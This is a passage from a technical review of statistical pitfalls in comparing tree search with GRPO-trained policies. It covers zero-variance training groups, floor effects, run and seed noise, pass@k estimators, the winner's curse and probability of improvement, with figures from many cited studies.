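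Koyluoglu's experiment comes closer to testing the cause. His method sorts the training problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. Before each update, it draws problems from the bins predicted to give mixed results. He compared this with drawing problems at random in ten training set-ups, which differed in the number of problems per update and rollouts per problem. The method removed between 55% and 96% of zero-variance groups and raised accuracy by 0.64 points on average, but the share removed had about zero correlation with the gain in accuracy. With only ten set-ups, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.63 to 0.63, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The results do show that a method can remove most zero-variance groups and still gain little accuracy, or even lose it, as happened in three of the ten set-ups.

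Small groups do worse, though not only because more of them give no training signal. When Zhang, Han and colleagues cut rollouts per problem from 16 to 8, 4 and 2, average accuracy fell from 34.0% to 32.1%, 31.3% and 28.2%. The untrained model scored 16.2%, so training with two rollouts per problem still kept about two thirds of the improvement. The smaller groups also meant fewer rollouts in total, which may explain part of the loss.

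*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) identifies another problem with small groups. The mean of a few rewards is a noisy baseline, and a single high reward can raise it enough to turn a decent rollout's advantage from positive to negative. This can happen only with graded rewards, because a success in a pass-or-fail group never falls below the mean. Kim's reward for GSM8K, for example, is 2 for an exact match, 1.5 for an equal number written differently and 0 otherwise. MC-GRPO replaces the mean with the median, which one unusual reward affects less, and draws an extra rollout so that there is a middle value.

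| Rollouts used in each update, per problem | GRPO | GRPO with an extra rollout | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

These are accuracies on GSM8K for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The middle column is a control for the extra sampling, which appears to explain little of the gain. The control for pairs is slightly uncertain because Kim lists the 83.5% result with three sampled rollouts in one place and four in another. Each setting has only one accuracy, with no range across training seeds. Using the median doesn't help when every reward in a group is zero, because the median is also zero.

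All-fail groups may matter most when a model starts with a low success rate. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to imitate worked solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes over the data, then applied GRPO with groups of eight. More imitation training raised pass@1 before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%, but the best pass@10 during GRPO, averaged over three seeds, fell from 80.6% with the shortest imitation training to 48.1% with the longest.

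In one seed of that version, pass@1 dropped to 2.0% by update 200. When the success rate is below 8.3%, more than half of all groups of eight contain no success, and at 2.0%, 85% contain none. This explains why training had trouble recovering, but groups without a signal cannot alone explain the fall. Aphale and Liu trace the fall to the long imitation phase, which left the model's outputs with too little variety. In a final evaluation with 128 samples per problem, the gap in pass@10 was also much smaller, at 59.7% against 55.3%. A stronger model, which started at 35% to 41%, showed no such reversal.

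If policy optimisation does poorly in a comparison with tree search, the starting model may be the reason. The same training method might do well with a model that produces more successes to learn from.

### Ties at zero

Tasks that both methods fail provide no information about which is better. Suppose search and the trained policy both fail the same 20 tasks in the invented benchmark of 50. Search still leads by four tasks, which is 8 percentage points if all 50 count and 13 if an evaluator removes those 20. Removing them increases the lead in percentage points but adds no evidence that search is better.

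When most tasks are too hard, scores cluster near zero and differences between methods disappear. This is called a floor effect. If one method has a 5% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and another has a 1% chance, a single run of each will leave both with a score of zero 29% of the time, even though the first method is five times as likely to solve any given task.

The upper bound helps show whether such a tie is informative. If a method solves none of 20 tasks, its average success probability could be as high as 14%. If it solves none of 50, the limit is 6%. Two methods that each score zero out of 50 are therefore unlikely to differ by ten points, but they could easily differ by three. Whether the tie is evidence of no real difference depends on how large a difference matters.

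Scores slightly above zero have the same problem. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) gives acceptance rates of 9.5%, 9.5% and 21.4% for three agents. On the 70 prompts with grades for all three, a paired test detected no difference between any two. Such a test depends on the tasks where only one of the two agents succeeds. According to *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), it needs at least six such tasks, all favouring the same agent, to reach the usual 5% significance level.

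A high pass mark can also make every reward zero. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored models on 40 programming contests. When the pass mark was the median human contestant's score, 9% of the 46 older models failed every contest. Raising it to the winner's score increased that share to 89%, although the models' programs were the same.

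### More samples

The simplest remedy is to sample more. If a method fails all 20 tasks in one run, the upper bound on its average success probability for those tasks is 14%. If it fails all of them in each of five runs, the bound falls to 3%, but this takes five times as much compute.

AERO, a training method from Zhang, Han and colleagues, starts with eight rollouts per problem, then adds two at a time to problems without a success until one succeeds or the budget runs out. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of problems with no successful rollout from 33.6% to 26.1%. Accuracy rose by only half a point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The clearer benefit was that total computation halved, mainly because AERO uses fewer of the rollouts in its updates.

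For problems that still have no success, AERO replaces the observed success rate with (successes + 1)/(rollouts + 2), which is 0.1 after eight failures. Every rollout then has a negative advantage, so the update is no longer zero. But this advantage comes from the assumed starting estimate and is the same for every rollout, because the rewards don't show which attempt came closest.

### Replacing uninformative groups

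DAPO generates a group of rollouts for a problem, discards the group if all the rewards are equal, and continues with new problems until the batch is full. In Koyluoglu's comparison, with eight problems per update and eight rollouts each, this raised accuracy from 40.2% to 42.5%. But DAPO generated 34,280 rollouts and used only 16,000 of them in updates. Counting only the rollouts used in updates would make DAPO appear to need as few as ordinary GRPO.

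Koyluoglu's own method reached 42.3% with 16,000 rollouts, because it chooses problems before generating anything. To sort the problems into bins, however, the untrained model first had to attempt each one eight times, which took 303,760 rollouts, 19 times as many as the training run. Researchers who train many models on the same problems can spread these sorting rollouts across their training runs, but a single comparison should include all of them in its total.

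With agents, another option is to stop a group partway. Zhai and Wang compare the eight action sequences after ten of the 30 steps and abandon the group if they are nearly identical. This shortened training by 10.7% on average over four seeds. In their test on 100 groups, the rule stopped 21, including four that it should have kept because they would have ended with a mixture of successes and failures.

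### Partial credit

Graded rewards make exact ties rare. When Koyluoglu trained a financial research agent whose reports earned credit for each criterion they met, only 1.1% of groups had zero variance. But a small difference in reward may just be noise in the judge's scoring, and GRPO can train on it as strongly as on a large one. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group with four rewards of 0.50 and four of 0.51 produces the same advantages as one with four zeros and four ones.

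Credit can also be given for individual steps. In TRCA, a language model writes a list of checks before training. The agent earns credit for actions that reveal relevant information or complete part of the task, and loses credit for invalid ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found useful signals of this kind in 72.2% of the actions in failed rollouts. But an agent can earn such credit without finishing a task.

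The main drawback of partial credit is that it measures something other than success and can reverse a ranking. In the WebShop results that Zhang, Chen and colleagues list, GPT-4o completed 23.7% of the purchases correctly, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a prompting method called ReAct completed 11.3%. But the Qwen model led by 40.1 to 31.8 on WebShop's partial-credit score, which rewards buying a product that meets some of the requirements.

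Many tasks have no natural partial score. Dong and colleagues found that only 18 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a measured quantity, such as running time, with a threshold. None of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified did. The way a benchmark combines partial scores also affects whether it can distinguish models. On a benchmark for speeding up code, averaging credit for partial speedups separated seven models into five statistically distinct tiers, while the official score, a type of average that failed tasks dominate, put all seven in the same tier.

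### Easier tasks

An evaluator can also choose tasks that the methods sometimes solve. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of training groups provide a signal when success probabilities are between 0.2 and 0.8. Similarly, both methods fail together less often on easier test tasks, but the conclusion then applies only to easier tasks. If search is most useful on hard problems, testing on easier ones may hide its advantage.

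The way the evaluator selects tasks can also bias the comparison. Suppose search has a 30% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and a 10% chance in the other half, while the policy has the reverse, so both average 20%. The evaluator runs search four times on every task and keeps the tasks it solves at least once. This keeps 76% of the tasks that suit search and 34% of those that suit the policy. In fresh runs on the remaining tasks, search will average 24% and the policy 16%, a lead of almost eight points even though the two methods are equally good on the full set. Reusing the screening runs as search's score would make the bias even larger.

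Aphale and Liu screened their training problems in a similar way, keeping those that one version of the model solved in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts. They chose a version from the middle of the range they were comparing. This limits the bias, but the screening may still have favoured versions similar to the one they chose.

Difficulty ratings from an unrelated model avoid this favouritism but can be inaccurate. Koyluoglu found that ratings from a stronger model identified only about a third of the problems that gave his model zero-variance groups. A fairer approach is to give both search methods the same number of trial runs, keep every task that either one solves, and score both on new runs.

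## How much results change when a run or a training is repeated

Even when an evaluator has chosen the tasks fairly, the scores would come out differently if the evaluator repeated the runs or the training.

### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run noise by running each configuration of a coding agent ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used three models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters. Each model ran in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. The researchers wrote nano-agent, the simpler scaffold, themselves, so none of the models could have been trained with it. DeepSWE-preview was trained with R2E-Gym. Each combination of model and scaffold ran at two temperatures, which made twelve configurations,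 120 runs and 60,000 trajectories (complete records of single attempts).

| Agent | Temperature | Mean of ten runs | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% and 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% and 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% and 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% and 25.2% |

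Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the lowest and highest run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The gap makes results look less stable than the standard deviation does because it grows with the number of runs. Among ten runs, it is typically about three standard deviations, and most runs are much closer to the mean than the lowest and highest are.

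The difference between two single-run scores is noisier than either score, because both vary. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.1, so two runs of the same agent can easily differ by two or three points. Bjarnason and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues (2026), whose experiments on the same benchmark had a median standard deviation of 1.2 points.

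### Why temperature zero doesn't help

At temperature zero, the standard deviation across runs did not fall for any of the six agents, and it rose for four. In theory, every run should be identical, because the model always takes the most probable next token. The rise is weak evidence that temperature zero increases variation, because a standard deviation of 1.5 measured from ten runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7.

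Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent perform worse. DeepSWE-preview's score dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. An evaluator who uses temperature zero to reduce noise may therefore be measuring a weaker agent, and the score may be just as noisy.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token to find where runs diverge. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. The median point of divergence was within the first 1% of the trajectory. Everything after that point, including the tool calls and their results, depends on the changed text.

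In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical, but then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The run that wrote "search" looked only in the file where it assumed the class was, then put its code in the wrong place and broke the syntax. The run that wrote "check" looked through the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

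Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences, though they did not test this. Early divergence affects the score only if it changes the outcome, and on many tasks it doesn't. For example, an agent can take a different route through an easy task in each of ten runs and pass every time.

### Solved once and solved every time

Repeated runs show how often the outcome does change. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent m times on each task, and task i has cᵢ successes. The standard estimators are

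pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. For each task, the formulas go through every possible set of k attempts among the m and count the sets with at least one success, or with nothing but successes.

If an agent solves a task in three of ten attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five of those attempts. Only 21 of these sets contain no success, so the task contributes 1 − 21/252, or 92%, to pass@5. It contributes nothing to pass^5, which requires all five attempts to succeed. A simpler method puts the observed rate of 30% into 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which gives 83%. That method is biased downward on average because the formula is concave in p, so errors in the observed rate don't cancel. Counting sets avoids this bias as long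 as the set size k is no larger than the number of attempts m.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the chance of success varies so much between tasks. In a typical set of five runs, the agent never solves 47% of the tasks and always solves 15.5%, which leaves about 37% with mixed results. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, which had a pass@1 of 63.5%, 27% of tasks had mixed results.

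Newer models' results also vary between attempts. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in business software, most of them over 100 steps long. Keeping the best of three attempts at each task raised the average partial-credit score of four models by about eight points. That gain reflects variation within each task. A run's total score varies much less, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel.

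### A formula for run noise

The variation within tasks determines how much the total varies. A single attempt at task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the agent's success probability. The attempts on different tasks are independent, so their variances add up. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks N, which gives

run noise = √(sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N.

Tasks that the agent always or never solves add nothing to the run noise. For example, if an agent averages 50% on a benchmark of 50 tasks, the run noise is zero when it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, but 7.1 points when it has an even chance on every task.

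For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the measured run noise was 1.5 points on 500 tasks, so the sum under the root is about (0.015 × 500)², or 56, which is 0.11 per task. On 50 tasks of the same kind, the sum would be about 5.6 and the run noise √5.6/50, or about 4.7 points, which is √10 times the noise on 500 tasks.

In the invented benchmark of 50 tasks, search scored eight points higher than the trained policy. If each score has run noise of 4.7 points, the difference between them has run noise of 4.7 × √2, or 6.6 points. Two equally good methods would then differ by at least eight points in roughly one in four comparisons, even without counting variation between training runs.

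An evaluator with repeated runs should estimate run noise from the individual tasks. For a task solved in cᵢ of m runs, the estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is cᵢ(m − cᵢ) / (m(m − 1)), which requires at least two runs. The more common method, taking the standard deviation of the total scores, discards most of the information. When Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each, the variance estimate had a typical error of about 70% when computed from the totals and about 3% when computed from individual questions, so the first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second.

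Run noise can only be approximated from a single run. Wang found that success probabilities across a benchmark often follow a U-shaped beta distribution, in which many tasks are nearly always or nearly never solved. Under that distribution, the run noise is √(p̄(1 − p̄)/(2N)), where p̄ is the average score. For the twelve configurations of Bjarnason and colleagues, this formula gives 1.2 to 1.5 points, which fits the measured 0.7 to 1.8 reasonably well, given that each measurement comes from ten runs.

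### Run noise and task noise

Wang separates run noise from task noise with the law of total variance. For one pass-or-fail attempt per task, it is

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The average on the right produces run noise, and the variance of the pᵢ produces task noise. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the left side is 0.226 and the run part is about 0.113, so the task part is also about 0.113. Over 500 tasks, each part alone gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the two together give 2.1. Running the agent ten times divides the run part of the variance by ten but does not change the task part, so the combined standard deviation only falls from 2.1 to 1.6 points.

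Run noise matters more relative to task noise when two methods are compared on the same tasks than when one method is scored alone. The same tasks tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the task noise cancels, but the run noise of the two methods is independent and does not cancel. In Wang's comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, run noise usually exceeded task noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the task part of the standard error was typically less than half of the run part. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the task part was about a sixth of the run part. Repeating runs can therefore improve the precision of a comparison much more than that of a single score.

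How much results change between repeated runs depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, run noise was larger than task noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, although the total noise was about the same.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 if each task has the same outcome on every run and 0 if all tasks have the same success probability. They ran search agents 64 times per question on GAIA, whose questions require tools and several steps, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents.

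On FRAMES, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.71, depending on the model. On the two easier levels of GAIA, it was 0.56 to 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.75 to 0.77 for GPT-5. On the hardest level, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with a correlation of 0.30, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between repeated runs on the same questions. GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.63.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation also improves. But a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean less run noise, because the correlation is only the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. For pass-or-fail results, the run noise of a single run is √((1 − correlation) × p̄(1 − p̄)/N), where p̄ is the average success rate and N is the number of questions. With the 26 questions of the hardest GAIA level, this gives 4.1 points for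 GPT-4o and 5.9 for GPT-5. GPT-5 has the better correlation but the noisier score, because its success rate is closer to 50%. Its lead of 37.6 points is about five times the run noise of the difference, which makes it convincing whether the correlation rose or fell.

Their paper also includes a standard error, √(p̄(1 − p̄)/(number of attempts)), calculated as if the 64 attempts at each question were attempts at 64 different questions. For GPT-5 on those 26 questions, this formula gives 1.2 points. Their variance decomposition gives a standard error of 7.8 points for a claim about questions of this type, nearly all of it from task noise.

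### What another training would have produced

Ten runs of a trained policy show how well that policy performs, but not how well another policy trained with the same recipe would perform. Bjarnason and colleagues cite an early warning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), in which Henderson and colleagues had difficulty reproducing baseline results.

A training seed affects several things at once. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to locate items on a screen, three GRPO trainings started from the same model and differed only in the seed. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts the training used, their order, and which rollouts the model sampled.

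To combine seed noise with run noise, write the score of run j of the model from training s as

score = μ + aₛ + eₛⱼ.

Here μ is the average that the recipe would reach over many trainings, aₛ is the luck of one training, and eₛⱼ is the luck of one run. All m runs of a trained model share the same aₛ. With S trainings there are only S independent draws of it, but S × m draws of the run luck, so

variance of the average score = σ²seed / S + σ²run / (S × m).

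Increasing m shrinks only the second term, so with a single training the variance cannot fall below σ²seed, however often the evaluator runs the model.

A search on a fixed model has no seed term, so its variance is σ²run/m, which more runs can reduce as far as the budget allows. The table applies this to 50 tasks, with run noise of 4.7 points for each method and an invented seed standard deviation of 2 points, and leaves out task noise.

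| Runs of the search | Trainings of the policy | Runs per trained model | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.9 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 2.3 points |

With one run per training, seed noise hardly matters because run noise is so much larger. With ten runs per training, seed noise is the largest single part of the total noise. Five trainings with two runs each bring the noise almost as low as one training with a hundred runs. They use a tenth of the benchmark runs but need five times as much training.

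The asymmetry has two limits. A search method that relies on a trained value network, as ReSCALE does, also has a training seed. And a claim about one particular released model doesn't need a training-seed term, because nobody intends to retrain that model.

The shortcut of estimating noise from individual tasks doesn't work for training seeds. Wang explains that the shortcut requires luck to affect each question separately, whereas a training seed can raise or lower the scores on many questions together. In his SWE-bench example, averaging the predictions of five successive checkpoints raised one training run's lead over another from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. That is strong evidence that one of the two trained models is better, but much weaker evidence about the recipes, because each was trained only once.

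The effect of seeds also differs between benchmarks. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found significant differences more often than chance would produce on one question-answering set, and less often on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose how a passage continues.

### Measured seed noise

Several papers from 2026 train with GRPO and a rival method, using three seeds for each. *The Illusion of Diversity* tests VEPO; *QLPO* tests a method that aims at shorter answers; *Bringing Value Models Back* tests VC-PPO, which trains a value model alongside the policy; and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* tests Cue-GRPO. In the table, the number after each mean is the standard deviation across the three trainings.

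| Rival method and measure | GRPO | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEPO, 1.5-billion model, six benchmarks | 48.4 ± 0.5 | 50.6 ± 0.6 | 2.2 |
| VEPO, 7-billion model, six benchmarks | 58.9 ± 0.4 | 61.1 ± 0.4 | 2.2 |
| QLPO, 7-billion model, five benchmarks | 68.7 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.4 | 0.3 |
| QLPO, 3-billion model, five benchmarks | 43.0 ± 0.7 | 43.4 ± 0.6 | 0.4 |
| VC-PPO, six benchmarks | 50.0 ± 0.4 | 50.9 ± 0.4 | 0.9 |
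| Cue-GRPO, 7-billion model, AIME pass@1 | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 8.4 ± 0.2 | 0.1 |

With three trainings per method and a seed standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.4 points. VEPO's lead is more than five times that, and it appeared in every pair of seeds. QLPO's lead in accuracy is smaller than the standard error, but three seeds are plenty to support its main claim, that it shortens answers, because its answers were 27% shorter on the larger model and 49% shorter on the smaller one.

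The Cue-GRPO results on AIME, a mathematics competition with hard problems, show how a single seed can affect scores.

| Seed | GRPO pass@1 | Cue-GRPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@256 | Cue-GRPO pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 44.4% | 46.7% |

The paper's main experiment uses seed 42. With that seed, Cue-GRPO leads GRPO by a full point in pass@1, but GRPO leads with the other two seeds. In pass@256, Cue-GRPO leads with all three seeds, although the gap is again largest with seed 42. Which method looks better after one training run can therefore depend on the seed for one measure and not for another.

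Some of the spread in scores between seeds comes from run noise. When each trained model's score is averaged over m runs, the variance between those scores is on average σ²seed + σ²run/m. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, the three GRPO models scored 26.5%, 24.2% and 24.6% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 16 attempts per problem. The standard deviation of these scores is 1.2 points. If the beta approximation holds there, run noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the scores provide no evidence of a seed effect on that benchmark. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) examines the two kinds of variation separately, with three trainings per method in one analysis and repeated evaluation sampling in another.

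The figures of 0.4 to 0.7 points are very rough estimates, because they rest on three trainings. With so few, a measured standard deviation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from 0.3 to 3.1. The figures are also mostly for averages over five or six benchmarks, which vary less than scores on a single benchmark. And they don't carry over from one training recipe to another. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the standard deviation across seeds of a score for political agreement varied more than sixfold, from 0.012 to 0.076, across three models and five ways of training them.

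None of these measurements covers agents on long tasks, where seed noise may well be larger because successes are rarer. When some trainings collapse and others don't, as in the coding experiment by Aphale and Liu, the standard deviation summarizes the results poorly, and a single training cannot show how often collapse occurs.

### Trees in training, with one training each

Tree-GRPO (Ji and colleagues) and TreeRL (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) both use trees to generate training rollouts. Their papers mainly compare them with training on independent rollouts, and neither gives results from repeated trainings.

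On questions that need several facts, Tree-GRPO beat GRPO with all five starting models, by 7.8, 5.0, 10.1, 1.4 and 3.5 points on average over four test sets. If the two methods were equally good, Tree-GRPO would win all five comparisons only about 3% of the time, so its overall advantage is unlikely to be pure luck. Testing five different models therefore helps rule out chance, though only partly as well as training with five seeds would.

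The size of any one gap is much less certain. Ji and colleagues also trained each model with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, and its scores ranged from 3.4 points below GRPO's to 2.4 points above. Some of that spread may come from real differences in how the models respond to the two methods. Still, the spread makes Tree-GRPO's 1.4-point lead on the 7-billion-parameter model hard to distinguish from chance variation between training runs.

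The test sets also differ in size. HotpotQA has 7,405 questions, so the combined noise from runs and tasks is about 0.6 points per score. Tree-GRPO's 3.4-point lead there, with a 3-billion-parameter model, must therefore come from the method or from chance variation in training. Bamboogle has only 125 questions but counts as much as HotpotQA in the average. Its noise is over four points per score, and Tree-GRPO's 6.4-point lead on it equals eight questions.

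The small Bamboogle set can even reverse a trend. When GRPO's budget rose from four to eight rollouts per prompt, its average score fell from 31.8% to 31.4%, although its scores on the three larger sets all rose slightly. The fall came entirely from four Bamboogle questions.

Hou and colleagues took more care over run noise, evaluating each model three times on MATH500 and 32 times on AIME 2024. If a single pass over the 30 AIME problems has run noise of 5.6 points, as the beta approximation suggests, averaging 32 passes reduces it to about one point. On a 14-billion-parameter model, TreeRL scored 28.0% on AIME against 22.2% for ordinary training, a larger difference than run noise would explain. But evaluating one trained model 32 times does not reduce σ²seed.

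TreeRL's average score was higher than ordinary training's with all three starting models, by 2.1, 2.9 and 1.3 points. If the two methods were equally good, three wins out of three would happen by chance one time in eight. TreeRL also trained on 30 responses per prompt, compared with 16 for ordinary training, though both generated a similar amount of text. With only 16 responses, TreeRL's average on the 14-billion-parameter model fell to 41.3%, close to the 41.6% of ordinary training. Each of these two figures comes from a single training run, so it remains unclear whether the extra responses account for the whole gain.

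### A search repeated with five seeds

*Agent-UCT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports runs of search methods repeated with five seeds. Its system, AgentUCT, searches for a good workflow, which is a fixed sequence of retrieval steps and model calls for answering questions. It adds a penalty to UCT for branches that would be expensive to evaluate. Each visit tests a workflow on 150 questions. The model's weights stay fixed, so only the search varies between seeds.

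On HotpotQA, the workflows chosen by AgentUCT averaged 69.6 F1 (a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words), with a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds. Those chosen by ordinary UCT averaged 68.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1. AgentUCT scored higher in all five seeds, but in one seed both searches chose the same workflow, and the 0.07-point difference came from running it twice. If the two methods were equally good, AgentUCT would win all of the other four seeds 6% of the time.

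Each search had completed only about 18 evaluations at that point, and a version that picked branches at random averaged 68.8, higher than UCT. With so few visits, it is unclear whether UCT's rule helped.

On GSM8K, which method scored higher depended on the seed. At the smallest budget, AgentUCT averaged 93.1%, compared with 91.6% for AFlow, a method that repeatedly edits its best programs. AgentUCT won with two seeds, lost with two and tied with one. It led by seven points with one seed, and the differences with the other four almost cancelled out. If Li and colleagues had run only that seed, AgentUCT would have looked far better than AFlow, but running only one of the two seeds it lost would have reversed the ranking. At the largest budget, AgentUCT led UCT by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across seeds. It won with three seeds, tied with one and lost with one.

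None of these studies compares a tree search at run time with a trained policy while repeating both the runs and the training. The AgentUCT experiments repeat the search but have no trained policy, while the GRPO papers repeat the training without any search at run time. Tree-GRPO and TreeRL use their trees only to generate training data. To estimate how much chance could change such a comparison, an evaluator has to combine run noise from one set of experiments with seed noise from another, on different models and tasks.

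## How the search budget and the choice of a winner change the ranking

Run noise and seed noise can raise or lower a score, but selecting the highest score only biases it upward. The winning score is therefore usually too high, both when researchers publish the best of several versions of a method, as they often do, and when a search returns its highest-scoring candidate. Increasing the search budget can also change the ranking, even moving a method from last place to first.

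### Why the highest score overstates quality

Suppose two versions of an agent each have a true score of 40%, and each measured score is independently equally likely to be 30% or 50%. The higher of the two scores is 50% three-quarters of the time and 30% otherwise, so it averages 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 30 = 45%. Each version's measured score still averages 40%, so the extra five points come from picking the higher one.

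Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, report that with normally distributed noise, the highest score among four equally good candidates is on average 1.03 standard deviations above their true value, and the highest among sixteen is 1.77 above. On the invented benchmark of 50 tasks, with run noise of 4.7 points, the highest-scoring of sixteen equally good versions would score 8.3 points too high on average. If researchers picked the highest-scoring of sixteen versions of a tree search but ran only one version of an equally good trained policy, they should expect the tree search to lead by about eight points, as in the example.

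Real candidates differ in quality, so picking the winner does some good. If their true scores have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, then

winner's measured lead over the average candidate = κ × √(s² + e²)

share of that lead that is real = s² / (s² + e²),

where κ is the 1.03 or 1.77 above. With sixteen candidates, s = 2 and e = 4.7, the measured lead is 9.0 points and the real one is 1.4.

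*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two quantities: the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value, and regret, which is the loss from choosing an option that is not the best. If all the candidates are equally good, regret is zero no matter how inflated the winner's score is. Testing the winner again on fresh tasks corrects the score, but it cannot recover a better candidate that the first test rejected.

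Hu and Tang measured the inflation in a pre-registered study of language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions the loop had not used removed the average bias, though a single estimate of the gain was still off by about six points. Larger sets led to better instructions on one of the two tasks and made no clear difference on the other.

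### Scaffolds that won on three evaluations

In code evolution, a language model writes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model then uses some of the earlier programs to write new ones. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared such systems with much simpler methods. In one experiment, the programs were agent scaffolds that answered AIME questions with up to ten calls to a small model. Two evolution systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, searched for good scaffolds. The simpler method, random sampling, had a model write 50 scaffolds independently and kept the highest-scoring one.

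Each search picked its winner on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, with three evaluations per question. On AIME 2025, the winners' accuracy fell by more than ten points. The accuracy of hand-written scaffolds that take a majority vote fell by only about five points, so harder questions probably explain only part of the winners' drop. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the winners ten times per question on AIME 2024, they also found lower accuracy than the searches had recorded.

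The noise was large enough to cause this. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 evaluations per question. By that estimate, the standard deviation with three evaluations is about 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about five points too high, which is roughly the part of the drop that harder questions don't explain.

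With three evaluations, random sampling appeared to be the best search method, although simple majority voting beat all the searches on the 2025 questions. With ten evaluations, random sampling and ShinkaEvolve were indistinguishable, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating the one from random sampling.

### Probability of improvement

That 0.49 is a probability of improvement, a measure that Agarwal and colleagues introduced for deep reinforcement learning in 2021. It is the chance that one run of method A scores higher than one run of method B, with a tie counting as half. To estimate it from repeated runs, an evaluator can compare every run of A with every run of B:

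P(A > B) = (pairs that A wins + half the tied pairs) / all pairs.

The measure can disagree with the average. In an example from Gideoni and colleagues, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, at 20.8%, but the first wins 90% of the time. The average is the better guide for someone who will use the scaffold many times and cares about the total number of correct answers.

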